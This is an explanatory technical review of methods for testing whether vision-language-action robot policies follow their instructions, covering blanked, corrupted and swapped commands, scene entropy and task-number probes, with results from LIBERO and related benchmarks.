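# Testing whether robot policies follow their instructions: blank, corrupted and swapped commands

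## What the tests ask, and the robots and benchmarks they use

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a model that turns camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction into robot movements. The instruction should determine which task the robot performs. Researchers test this by blanking the instruction, corrupting it or swapping it for a different one, and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes.

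A task from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for such policies, shows why the check is needed. A robot arm faces several groceries and a basket, and is told to put the alphabet soup in the basket. The task is one of ten that differ in which grocery the robot must fetch. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that a policy named OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 98.4% of attempts across the ten tasks with the instruction and 98.2% without it. An average of 98.2% over ten equally weighted tasks means that, without an instruction, the policy succeeded in at least 82% of attempts at each task, including the one with the soup.

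The policy may respond to the instruction but not need it in this scene, or the instruction may have no effect, so that the policy would fetch the soup even when asked for the milk. The success rate on the soup task is the same in either case.

### From image and text to movement

RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, was the first model to be called a VLA. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes how it works. The model receives a prompt containing the request, along with an image from the robot's camera. It returns a short string of numbers that set the gripper's position, rotation and opening. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats with the same prompt. A simple task can take dozens of rounds.

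Later policies follow the same scheme with more inputs and longer outputs. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA. OpenVLA-OFT converts each camera view into 256 vectors and joins them to the vectors for the instruction and, if the set-up supplies it, one vector for the robot's state. On LIBERO it predicts eight time steps of movement at once, with seven numbers per step: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The robot carries out all eight steps before the policy receives a new image. An instruction is usually a few dozen tokens (the word fragments a model processes), while the images produce hundreds or thousands. Fang and colleagues suspect this imbalance weakens the influence of the text.

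OpenVLA's developers started with a model for images and text and trained it on about a million recorded robot episodes. To use OpenVLA on a particular robot, a laboratory then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through each task by remote control. Each demonstration stores the images, the movements and the instruction. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task.

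Fine-tuning adjusts the model until its movements match the demonstrator's. OpenVLA-OFT is trained to minimise the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated movements, which does not directly reward using the instruction. If every demonstration in a certain scene shows the soup going into the basket, the model can predict the movements accurately from the image alone. It can then learn to infer the task from the scene's appearance instead of the instruction, a habit Fang and colleagues call a vision shortcut. Kim and colleagues had already seen this problem on a real two-armed robot, where the model relied on visual cues instead of the instruction. They added a component that feeds the text into the image processing, but only for that robot, so the LIBERO version of OpenVLA-OFT lacks it.

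Five other policies, or families of policies, recur in the tests:

- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates continuous movements by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action step by step.
- π0.5 is its successor, which the company trained for use in unfamiliar surroundings.
- SmolVLA is a small model for inexpensive robots.
- X-VLA has 0.9 billion parameters and learned from the data of many different robot bodies.
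- GR00T is NVIDIA's family of openly available models, designed with humanoid robots in mind.

### Episodes and success

An episode is one attempt at one task. The simulator loads a saved starting state, and the policy acts until it completes the task or runs out of steps. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses a limit of 220 to 520 steps, depending on the group of tasks.

A success predicate is a programmed check of whether the robot has finished its task. It returns 1 if the simulated objects are in the required state and 0 otherwise. The LIBERO benchmark (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) builds these checks from simple conditions. For example, if the task is to open the top drawer and put the bowl in it, the episode succeeds and ends once the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. Formally, an episode succeeds if $g(s_t)=1$ for some $t \le H$, where $g$ is the predicate, $s_t$ is the state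 at step $t$ and $H$ is the step limit. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

The predicate checks only where the objects are, regardless of the instruction the policy received. When a tester blanks the soup instruction, the simulator still checks for soup in the basket. When a tester asks for the milk instead, the original predicate counts a correct delivery as a failure, so the tester has to supply a second predicate for the milk.

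### LIBERO's four suites

Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, but papers on VLA policies mostly report results on 40 of them, in four suites of ten. Each task has 50 standard starting states, which makes 500 episodes per suite. The gap between 98.4% and 98.2% in the soup example is therefore one episode.

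| Suite | What the robot does | What differs between the ten tasks | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Puts one of two identical black bowls on a plate | Where the right bowl stands | A separate layout for each task |
| Object | Puts one grocery in a basket | Which grocery | A separate scene for each task |
| Goal | Moves objects, opens a drawer or turns on a stove | The goal | One scene for all ten |
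| Long | Mostly chains two steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it | Objects, goals and rooms | Separate scenes, except for one pair of tasks |

The last column matters most for judging any test of instructions. In Goal, the robot always faces the same cabinet, stove, wine rack, bowl, plate, wine bottle and box of cream cheese, according to *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026). Goal's tasks, listed in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), include "turn on the stove", "put the bowl on the plate" and "push the plate to the front of the stove". A picture of the starting scene can't show which of these the user wants, though in the other suites it nearly always can. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) grouped LIBERO's tasks by starting scene and found that no two tasks in Spatial or Object share a scene. Their figure for Long corresponds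 to a single pair that does.

A scene with only one training task can still permit others. The soup scene contains other groceries that the robot could fetch, and every Spatial scene contains a second bowl. But the demonstrations in such a scene show only one task, and the standard evaluation tests only that one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks keep the instructions, objects, backgrounds and success predicates of the training tasks, and vary only the starting positions by small amounts. If a policy has learned to associate each scene with one task, that association therefore still holds in every Spatial and Object test.

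Liu and colleagues reported a related result in 2023, before VLA policies were common on the benchmark. When they replaced the encoded instructions in the Long suite with encodings of labels such as "Task 5", their learner did about as well. They concluded that the encoded instructions served, like labels, to tell the tasks apart. This is a less serious failure than ignoring the text, since a policy can rely on its instruction to identify the task without understanding the words.

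The tests also use three simulators besides LIBERO. CALVIN gives a robot chains of five instructions at a table and counts how many it completes. SimplerEnv reproduces two real robot set-ups in simulation, so that developers can try policies trained on real-world data. RoboCasa generates kitchens and their contents by program, so its scenes are much more varied than LIBERO's.

### Three changes to the instruction

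All three interventions change only the instruction's text and keep the scene, the starting state and the policy's parameters the same. They work as follows on the soup task.

- **Blank.** The policy receives an empty instruction. Nobody has asked for anything, so if the soup still lands in the basket, the choice of soup came from the scene.
- **Corrupt.** The policy receives text that no longer states a feasible task. It may be gibberish (Zhou and colleagues typed "xxx"), the original words in shuffled order, or a request for an object that is absent.
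- **Swap.** The policy receives a counterfactual instruction, meaning one for a different task that is feasible in the same scene, such as fetching the milk where milk stands among the other groceries.

Of the three tests, only a swapped command conflicts with the policy's habit and still has a correct response. It is unclear what a good policy should do with an empty or meaningless instruction. Standing still is sensible, but fine-tuning on successful demonstrations never taught the policy to do that. When a request for soup is swapped for a request for milk, the policy is correct only if it fetches the milk. The difficulty of a swap varies with the suite. In Goal, the fine-tuning data paired the scene with each of the other nine instructions. In the soup scene, the request for milk is a new combination, even if the policy has practised fetching milk elsewhere.

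After a command is swapped, the robot can perform the instructed task (which Fang and colleagues call a faithful outcome), perform the scene's training task (a biased outcome), complete some other task, or complete none. A success rate for the instructed task counts the last three as failures, but delivering soup when asked for milk is a different fault from reaching for the milk and dropping it. Some newer frameworks separate these cases automatically. *MESA* (2026) lists the feasible alternative tasks in each scene and detects when a failed run has completed one of them.

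### Earlier cases in question answering and navigation

Researchers in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture, ran into the same problem with text and image reversed. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, describe the best-known case, in which Goyal and colleagues found that a model could reach 87% accuracy on questions beginning "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", without using the picture or the rest of the question. In response, Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, a second version of the dataset that pairs similar images with different answers to the same question, so an answer guessed from the question alone can be right for at most one image of the pair. Swapping a robot's instruction applies the same idea, but keeps the scene fixed and changes the text.

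Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, extended the check to agents that move through simulated buildings. They replaced either the image or the text input of published models with zeros. On a task of following written directions through unfamiliar houses, the version without images succeeded in 22.1% of cases and the full model in 19.6%. On another, in which the agent had to approach an object named in a question, the version without the question stopped an average of 4.11 metres from the target and the full model 4.17. The first result reversed when the agent could stray from the demonstrated route during training. The full model then succeeded in 21.8% of cases and the best reduced version in 13.9%.

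The dataset's construction also mattered. On a question-answering benchmark whose makers had randomised the scenes to prevent guessing, models given only one input scored barely above the 41.7% achieved by choosing the most frequent answer, while the full model reached 88.3%. Thomason and colleagues advised researchers to report results with each input removed in turn, because comparing a model with random guessing does not reveal patterns in the data that let it answer without using every input.

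### Saturated benchmarks

High scores on robot benchmarks have become so common that they are little help in telling which policy is better. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. Three of the four benchmarks they studied were saturated by the end of November 2026: LIBERO, SimplerEnv and the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. On the fourth, RoboDojo, released in July 2026, the best policy in their analysis reached that success rate on 44% of the tasks. RoboCasa, which was not among the four, also leaves room for improvement, with a best published score of 79.2% in the audit by Jiang and colleagues.

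The best published LIBERO scores in that audit are between 98.8% and 100% on every suite, and an improvement of half a percentage point is two or three episodes in 500. Jiang and colleagues could establish statistical significance from the published averages for only 19.8% of the claims of a new best result on the benchmark. Policies with nearly equal scores can also differ in how much they rely on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 average 97.1% and 96.9% on LIBERO, but 69.1% and 51.7% without instructions.

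## Checking first whether the scene gives the task away

Before changing any instruction, a tester should count how many tasks go with each scene. If each scene has only one task, a policy that ignores its instructions can in principle succeed in every episode, so even a perfect success rate is not evidence that a policy used its instructions. The count also affects how to interpret results with blank or corrupted instructions, because a policy that keeps its score may be working in scenes where the image alone identifies the task.

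Counting takes only a list of the benchmark's tasks and scenes. A slower check is to train a policy without any text and measure how well it performs.

### An upper limit on what the instruction can add

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among $K$ equally likely options has $\log_2 K$ bits. Let $v$ be the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated movement. $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, averaged over the dataset. In the soup scene it is zero, because every demonstration has the same instruction. At the start of an episode in LIBERO's Goal suite, ten equally common instructions fit the same image, so $H(\ell\mid v)$ is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

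The conditional mutual information $I(\ell;a\mid v)$ measures how much the instruction helps to predict the movement once the image is known:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)$$

This quantity is symmetric. The instruction reduces uncertainty about the movement by exactly as much as the movement reduces uncertainty about the instruction, since both reductions equal $H(a\mid v)+H(\ell\mid v)-H(a,\ell\mid v)$. Therefore

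$$I(\ell;a\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the image and the movement. Instructions come from a discrete set, so this uncertainty can't be negative, and leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

In words, once the policy has the image, the instruction can add at most as much information about the movement as the image leaves uncertain about the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both derive this limit. *LangForce* uses the term "information collapse" for datasets in which this limit is close to zero.

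The mutual information can be well below the limit, because varied wording raises $H(\ell\mid v)$ even when the movement stays the same. Suppose half the soup demonstrations said "put the soup in the basket" and half said "place the soup into the basket". $H(\ell\mid v)$ would rise to one bit, but the mutual information would still be zero, and a policy could learn the movement without using the instruction.

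Xu and colleagues work out what the limit means for training. They consider a policy that learns by maximising the probability of the demonstrated movements. Its lowest achievable loss is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ if it receives the instruction and $H(a\mid v)$ if it doesn't, and the difference between the two is the mutual information. If $H(\ell\mid v)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, then

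$$H(a\mid v,\ell)\le H(a\mid v)\le H(a\mid v,\ell)+\varepsilon$$

The best vision-only policy is then at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy with both inputs, so a policy gains little in training by using the text.

OpenVLA-OFT minimises a different loss, the average absolute error. But the choice of loss doesn't matter when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, because the image then determines the instruction, so $\ell=f(v)$ for some function $f$. For any policy that uses both inputs, there is another that uses only the image, computes $f(v)$ from it, and moves the same way on every training pair.

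If the test uses the same pairs of scene and instruction as in training, these two policies behave identically in every episode and have the same success rate. Telling them apart requires a pairing of scene and instruction that was not in training.

Xu and colleagues also explain why $H(\ell\mid v)$ tends to be small in robot data. Each demonstration has many images but only one instruction, and images from demonstrations with different instructions seldom look alike. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it.

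Even in Goal, later images narrow down the task. The starting picture fits ten instructions, but once the gripper has closed on the wine bottle, only the tasks involving the bottle remain. The average uncertainty over all the images in an episode is therefore lower than 3.32 bits. The instruction matters most in the early steps, before the robot has committed to a task.

The same mutual information can guide dataset design. *CAST* (2025) proposes adding several alternative movements at the same observation, each with its own instruction. It also gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound is high when many different short commands are possible at one observation and the full instruction makes clear which one applies.

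### Scene entropy

Guo and colleagues turn the idea into a number that anyone can compute from a list of training tasks. They define scene entropy as the average uncertainty about the task once the starting scene is known:

$$H_{\text{scene}}=\sum_s p(s)\,H_s,\qquad H_s=\sum_t p(t\mid s)\log_2\frac{1}{p(t\mid s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of training demonstrations from scene $s$, and $p(t\mid s)$ is the share of that scene's demonstrations that show task $t$. $H_s$ is the uncertainty within scene $s$, and the first sum averages it over the scenes.

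If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula becomes simpler. A scene with $K_s$ tasks has an uncertainty of $\log_2 K_s$ and a weight of $K_s/K$, where $K$ is the total number of tasks:

$$H_{\text{scene}}=\sum_s \frac{K_s}{K}\log_2 K_s$$

Their own benchmark, RoboFollow, has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each, spread over six starting scenes. Four of the scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4. In one of the larger scenes, for example, the robot may have to pick up the block to the right of a red ball, or take the block to the left of a green ball and put it behind the red one. The calculation is

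$$\frac{(64\times 4)+(7\times 2.807)+(4\times 2)}{75}=\frac{283.65}{75}=3.782\text{ bits}$$

The factors 4, 2.807 and 2 are the base-2 logarithms of 16, 7 and 4. The result is about equal to the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely tasks.

LIBERO's four main suites total 0.880 bits. Goal's ten tasks contribute $(10/40)\log_2 10=0.830$ bits, the one shared scene in Long contributes the remaining 0.050, and Spatial and Object contribute nothing.

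This average can mislead. A benchmark with exactly two tasks in every scene would have an entropy of one bit, only slightly more than LIBERO, but no starting picture would identify the task. In LIBERO, 28 of the 40 tasks are the only task in their scene. Looking at each suite separately is safer.

The result also depends on what counts as a scene and as a task. Guo and colleagues group scenes by their objects, the range of positions those objects can take and any visible starting conditions. They ignore small random shifts in position and treat all wordings of an instruction as one task. If each slightly different arrangement counted as a new scene, almost any dataset would have an entropy near zero. If each wording counted as a new task, writing three versions of every instruction would add 1.58 bits without giving the robot any new choice.

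The same count sets an upper limit on the success rate of a policy that can't read its instructions. The best such a policy can do is attempt the same task every time it sees a given scene. If it completes only one task per episode and the test covers all tasks equally, the limit is the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks, which is 100% for Spatial and Object, 90% for Long, 10% for Goal and 8% for RoboFollow's training tasks.

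### At least two feasible goals

Scene entropy describes the training data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, instead set a rule for each test episode. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of goals that look plausible in the scene and that the robot could physically achieve, and let $g^*$ be the goal in the instruction. The rule requires

$$|\mathcal{G}|\ge 2,\qquad g^*\in\mathcal{G},\qquad \text{and only } g^* \text{ matches } \ell$$

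They call an episode that meets these conditions "text-indispensable". In one group of tasks, the robot must pick up a named object from six of different kinds. In another, it chooses among three objects of the same kind that differ in a property such as colour, size or material. A third group has two objects of the same kind, and the instruction identifies one by its position relative to a reference object.

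A policy that ignores the text can still succeed in some of these episodes. With two candidates, picking at random is right half the time, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a policy that tends to pick the most conspicuous object can also score fairly well. The baseline for a result should therefore be the chance level for the number of candidates, not zero.

A scene with several feasible goals also gives the task away if the training data always pair it with the same goal. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) identifies five other valid instructions for each scene in LIBERO's Object suite, so the robot could carry out any of six instructions there, and the scene satisfies the rule. Scene entropy is still zero, because each target comes with its own arrangement of other groceries, and a policy can learn which arrangement goes with which target.

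Having other feasible tasks in a scene makes it possible to test a swapped instruction, but a policy is more likely to learn to use instructions if it is also trained on several tasks in each scene. InstructMove also generates its layouts by program and tests on new ones, which makes it harder for a policy to succeed by memorizing a particular layout.

### Training a policy without instructions

Counting tasks shows whether a scene identifies its task in principle. Training a vision-only policy tests two things that counting doesn't: whether a policy can pick up the relevant visual differences, and whether scenes that seem ambiguous contain some clue that the person counting missed.

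A vision-only policy is trained without text, so its score measures how well a policy can do with only the images and demonstrations. Blanking the instruction of an already trained policy is a different test, because it gives the policy an input it may never have seen.

Lian and colleagues ran three such experiments with a policy that combines a 4-billion-parameter model for images and text with a movement generator like GR00T's. They hid the instruction throughout training and compared the resulting policy with the same kind of policy trained normally.

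One policy was trained on all four LIBERO suites together. Without instructions, it succeeded in 90.2% of attempts on Spatial (97.8% with instructions), 99.6% on Object (98.8% with) and 86.0% on Long (92.0% with). On Goal, it succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts without instructions, compared with 97.4% with them.

These results are close to the ceilings calculated from the task count. The Goal score is almost exactly 10%, the most a policy can score by completing one task out of ten. On Long, the vision-only policy scored 4 points below the 90% ceiling.

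Spatial fits the pattern least well. Each of its scenes has only one task, so the instruction adds no information, but the policy still did 7.6 points better with it. A likely reason is that Spatial's tasks differ mainly in where the right bowl stands. The picture shows which bowl is right, but the policy has to learn to work that out, and an instruction naming the location may make that easier. Zero scene entropy therefore means that a policy could do without the instruction, but some policies may still do worse without it.

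The second experiment used 24 tasks from RoboCasa, in which a humanoid robot handles objects on a tabletop. The vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the normal one in 47.8%. These scores are an important addition to the LIBERO results because neither is near 100%. They show that a benchmark can be difficult and still hardly test whether a policy uses its instructions.

For the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot demonstrations, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and tested in the SimplerEnv simulator. The vision-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions, but succeeded in almost none of its SimplerEnv attempts. A policy of the same design with instructions averaged a 55.2% success rate.

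Lian and colleagues take this as their main evidence that visual shortcuts fit the training data but fail in unfamiliar surroundings. The evidence is weaker than the LIBERO comparison. They describe the two losses as comparable, although one is about 60% higher than the other. A near-zero score is also ambiguous, because the policy may have chosen the wrong task or may have failed to control the arm in images that looked unlike its training data.

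The second possibility matters because a small policy that Jiang and colleagues trained on BridgeData V2 also scored 0.0% on SimplerEnv, even though it received the instruction.

If a policy does well without text, the scenes alone were sufficient. A low vision-only score is harder to interpret, because the task may need language or the policy may be too weak. Comparing the policy with an otherwise identical one that receives instructions helps to separate these explanations, especially when the vision-only policy does badly on one suite, such as Goal, but well on others.

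### Replacing the instruction with a task number

Goal passes the check so far, since no policy can score much above 10% without information about which task to do. Jiang and colleagues used a policy that cannot process language to test whether a score of 97% shows that a policy understands its instructions.

The probe has 90 million parameters and consists of an image encoder called DINOv2 and a small network that converts the encoder's output into movements. It had no large-scale training on robot data. The probe receives a task number instead of the instruction and uses it to look up a vector, which starts out random and changes during training. The vector for "turn on the stove" therefore has no built-in connection to the word "stove" or to other instructions that mention a stove.

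The table compares the probe with the vision-only policy of Lian and colleagues and the version of that policy that receives instructions. The ceiling is the highest score a policy can get if it completes one task per episode and doesn't know which task the user wants.

| Suite | Scene entropy (bits) | Ceiling without the instruction | Vision-only policy | Same design with instructions | Task-number probe |
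|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 100% | 90.2% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Object | 0 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 3.322 | 10% | 9.8% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Long | 0.200 | 90% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 92.4% |

The probe came within one percentage point of the best published result on Spatial, Object and Goal, and was 6.4 points behind on Long. OpenVLA, which is almost 80 times larger and does read the instruction, scored between 53.7% and 88.4% on the four suites.

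Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, chosen by their scores on the test itself, which inflates the reported results. The versions from the end of training scored 98.2% on Spatial, 99.4% on Object, 94.8% on Goal and 88.0% on Long. The selection doesn't affect the main point, because the Goal score is far above the 10% ceiling even without it.

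A Goal scene leaves 3.32 bits of uncertainty about which of the ten tasks the user wants, and a number from one to ten supplies exactly that much information. A policy given the number doesn't have to know what a stove is, or that "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" refer to the same object. It can learn ten movements and attach one to each number. Instructions in words can also serve as labels, provided that the policy can tell the ten sentences apart.

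A high Goal score is therefore evidence that the instruction affects what the policy does, but not that the policy understands the words. Goal's scene doesn't identify the task, so it provides stronger evidence of this than the "Task 5" labels that Liu and colleagues used in Long.

Varying the wording makes the labelling only slightly harder if the set of tasks stays fixed. CALVIN has 34 tasks, each with many phrasings. *TOPS* (2026) reports a test with 358 of these phrasings, in which a small language model turned each sentence into a vector and a classifier assigned the vector to one of the 34 tasks. The classifier was right for 98.6% of phrasings it had not seen in training.

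Using the image-and-text model CLIP to choose the task name with the most similar vector worked for only 32.7% of new phrasings. Sorting new phrasings into known tasks therefore takes some training, but a component that does nothing else can do it almost perfectly.

On CALVIN itself, Jiang and colleagues gave the probe the correct task number for each phrasing. It completed an average of 3.1 to 3.9 instructions out of five, depending on its training scenes. The best published results are between 4.5 and 4.8. The task number is therefore enough for a respectable score, but the leading policies have some further advantage.

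The probe did much worse on RoboCasa, scoring 18.8% against a best published score of 79.2%. This doesn't mean that RoboCasa requires language, because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task there, so no model needed a number or an instruction to identify its task. The failures must have come from trouble with seeing or moving, in kitchens that vary more than LIBERO's scenes.

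Lian and colleagues' RoboCasa experiment, which used a different set of tasks, showed that instructions made little difference to the score. The benchmark may therefore be a poor test of instruction following, even if it is hard to solve with a small model.

### From the benchmark to a particular policy

The check can show that a policy's success rate isn't evidence that it reads its instructions, but it can't show that the policy doesn't read them. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that someone can pass by memorising the answers. Passing such a test doesn't prove that someone can drive, but many people who pass may still drive well.

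Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that the shortcut causes training to end in a vision-only policy. The inequality shows only that such a policy would fit the data almost as well as one that also uses the instruction. It doesn't determine which of the two training will find.

Xie and Alanwar tested the stronger claim by adding a shortcut to Goal. They painted a coloured square in the corner of the main camera image in every training demonstration, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square identified the task in every frame, so the instruction was redundant. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images with the OpenVLA-OFT method, and a second copy on the original images for comparison.

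At test time, the square was for one task and the instruction was for another. The policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, nearly the same as the 93% for a copy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes. It had not learned the visual cue, even though the cue was always correct during training.

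Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that OpenVLA could already process instructions before fine-tuning, so it fit the demonstrations early on using the text, and little error remained from which to learn what the colours meant. The square covered only one sixty-fourth of one camera's image, and the policy might have relied on a more prominent cue. They also trained each version only once.

The arrangement of objects in LIBERO's Object suite gives the task away, but policies differ in how often they follow a changed instruction there. When Xie and Alanwar asked for a different grocery from the one in the demonstrations, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the requested item in at most 1% of episodes and π0.5 in 28%. The scene entropy is zero for both policies, so the difference must come from the models and their training.

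## Running the policy with an empty instruction

The blank-instruction test gives a trained policy an empty instruction and counts how often the robot still completes the task it was trained to do in that scene. The test needs no retraining and no new tasks, so anyone with the policy's weights and the simulator can run it.

### Procedure

The tester runs every episode twice, once with the normal instruction and once with an empty one. Both runs use the same starting state, policy parameters, success predicate, step limit and number of actions per camera image. The blank score is the success rate across the runs with the empty instruction.

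A published success rate is a poor substitute for the first run with normal instructions, because execution settings also affect success. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, given its normal instructions on LIBERO's Object suite, succeeded in 83.2% of episodes when the robot carried out 50 actions per image and in 99.4% when it carried out ten. A tester who removed the instruction at 50 actions per image and compared the result with a published score of 98% would blame the missing text for about 15 points that the execution setting had caused.

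The blank score also needs to be interpreted separately for each suite, because the ceilings calculated from the task count differ so much. The ceilings average 75% over the four suites, so OpenVLA-OFT's 69.1% without instructions is close to the most a policy can score without knowing which task the user wants.

### Ways to remove the text

An empty string removes the instruction but leaves the fixed wording around it. OpenVLA's prompt, for example, asks what action the robot should take to do the task, so an empty string leaves the question unfinished. A tester can instead drop the text tokens altogether, or mask them so that the rest of the network can't use them. Another option is a neutral prompt, which replaces the instruction with words that name no task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used strings of function words with as many tokens as the original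 instruction, which kept the rest of the prompt in its usual position.

The policy always received a complete instruction during fine-tuning, so all of these inputs are unfamiliar to it. An empty string shortens the prompt and shifts whatever comes after the instruction. The weights the network gives its inputs must sum to one, so dropping or masking the text moves the text's usual share to the images. A neutral prompt has the normal length but contains a sentence unlike any in the demonstrations. If success falls, the cause may be the missing information, the unfamiliar input, or both.

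A developer could make blank instructions a familiar input by removing some instructions at random during fine-tuning. But this produces a different policy, and Fang and colleagues found that a π0.5 trained this way depended more on the scene.

The studies removed the text in different ways. Grant et al. and Ide et al. used an empty string in their main blank tests. When Fang et al. trained vision-only versions of their policies, they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction inside its usual prompt, but gave π0, π0.5 and X-VLA no text tokens. They may have done the same in their blank tests.

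### Results on the four LIBERO suites

Fei, Wang and colleagues first reported the effect in OpenVLA-OFT in October 2025, in *LIBERO-Plus*, a study that altered LIBERO's scenes and instructions in seven ways. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 97.1% to 81.5%, much less than moving the camera did. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policy understood the new wording, picked out a few keywords, or made little use of the text. When they then removed the instruction entirely, the success rate on Object barely changed.

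Fang and colleagues later ran the test on three policies:

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 | None | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
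| π0.5 | None | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT had instructions throughout its training, but when run without them, it scores almost the same as the policy that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone. The largest difference is 7 points, on Spatial.

The 0.2-point difference on Object is too small to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT's scores with instructions exactly match its developers' published results, and two of them, 97.9% and 94.5%, are impossible in a run of 500 episodes. The scores with instructions therefore probably come from the original publication, which used separate weights for each suite, whereas Fang and colleagues tested weights trained on all four suites together. The two versions perform similarly in normal use, averaging 97.1% and 97.6% in tests by Fei and colleagues, so the mismatch doesn't affect the larger drops.

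π0 and π0.5 lose much more than OpenVLA-OFT on Object, although the arrangement of groceries gives the task away to all three. The count of tasks per scene therefore sets an upper limit on the blank score but doesn't predict how close to it a particular policy will come.

Grant and colleagues extended the comparison to five policies. Each cell gives the success rate with the normal instruction, then the rate with an empty one.

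| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.0% → 58.0% | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | not reported |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 55.0% | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 86.4% → 56.6% |
| X-VLA | 98.0% → 48.0% | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 87.6% → 28.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | not reported | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | 83.0% → 67.0% |
| SmolVLA | not reported | 89.2% → 0.0% | not reported | not reported |

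SmolVLA was the only policy that never succeeded on Object, failing all 500 episodes. In a smaller test, it failed 12 out of 12 times when the prompt was empty, a single token or irrelevant text, and succeeded 11 out of 12 times with the real instruction.

Grant and colleagues also tested a version of SmolVLA fine-tuned on MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks grouped by difficulty, and got nearly the opposite result. On the easy tasks, it succeeded in 85.0% of episodes with instructions and 82.0% without them. On the hard tasks, removing the instructions lowered success from 62.0% to 41.0%. The two versions share an architecture, so the collapse on Object must come from how the LIBERO version was trained or run.

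Grant and colleagues conclude that policies need language only when the scene leaves the task ambiguous. The difference between Object and Goal fits this well for four of their five policies. The exception is SmolVLA on LIBERO, which needs an instruction even when the scene already identifies the task.

### What the policies do on Goal

The studies agree most closely on the Goal suite. Ide and colleagues ran eight policies there with an empty instruction, and each succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes. X-VLA scored 9.2%, MolmoAct2 5.8%, π0.5 4.8%, VLA-JEPA 4.6% and EVO-1 3.6%, while π0 and two versions of SmolVLA scored zero. With their normal instructions, the eight policies scored between 77.6% and 97.6%.

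Because all ten Goal tasks share a scene, the blank score also reveals how often a policy completes any of them. Let $c_k$ be the probability that the policy, given no instruction, completes task $k$ within the step limit. The policy can't know which task the tester is checking, so these probabilities are the same in every test. The blank score $S$ is their average:

$$S=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}c_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{10}c_k=10\,S$$

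The sum is the average number of Goal tasks that the policy would complete per episode if the simulator let each episode run to the step limit. This assumes that the small differences between the tasks' saved starting states don't affect which task the policy attempts.

OpenVLA-OFT's 10.0% therefore corresponds to one completed task per episode, and X-VLA's 9.2% to 0.92. With an empty instruction, both policies seem to select one of the tasks they were trained on and carry it out competently. The π0 tested by Fang and colleagues completes about one task in every three episodes, and SmolVLA completes none.

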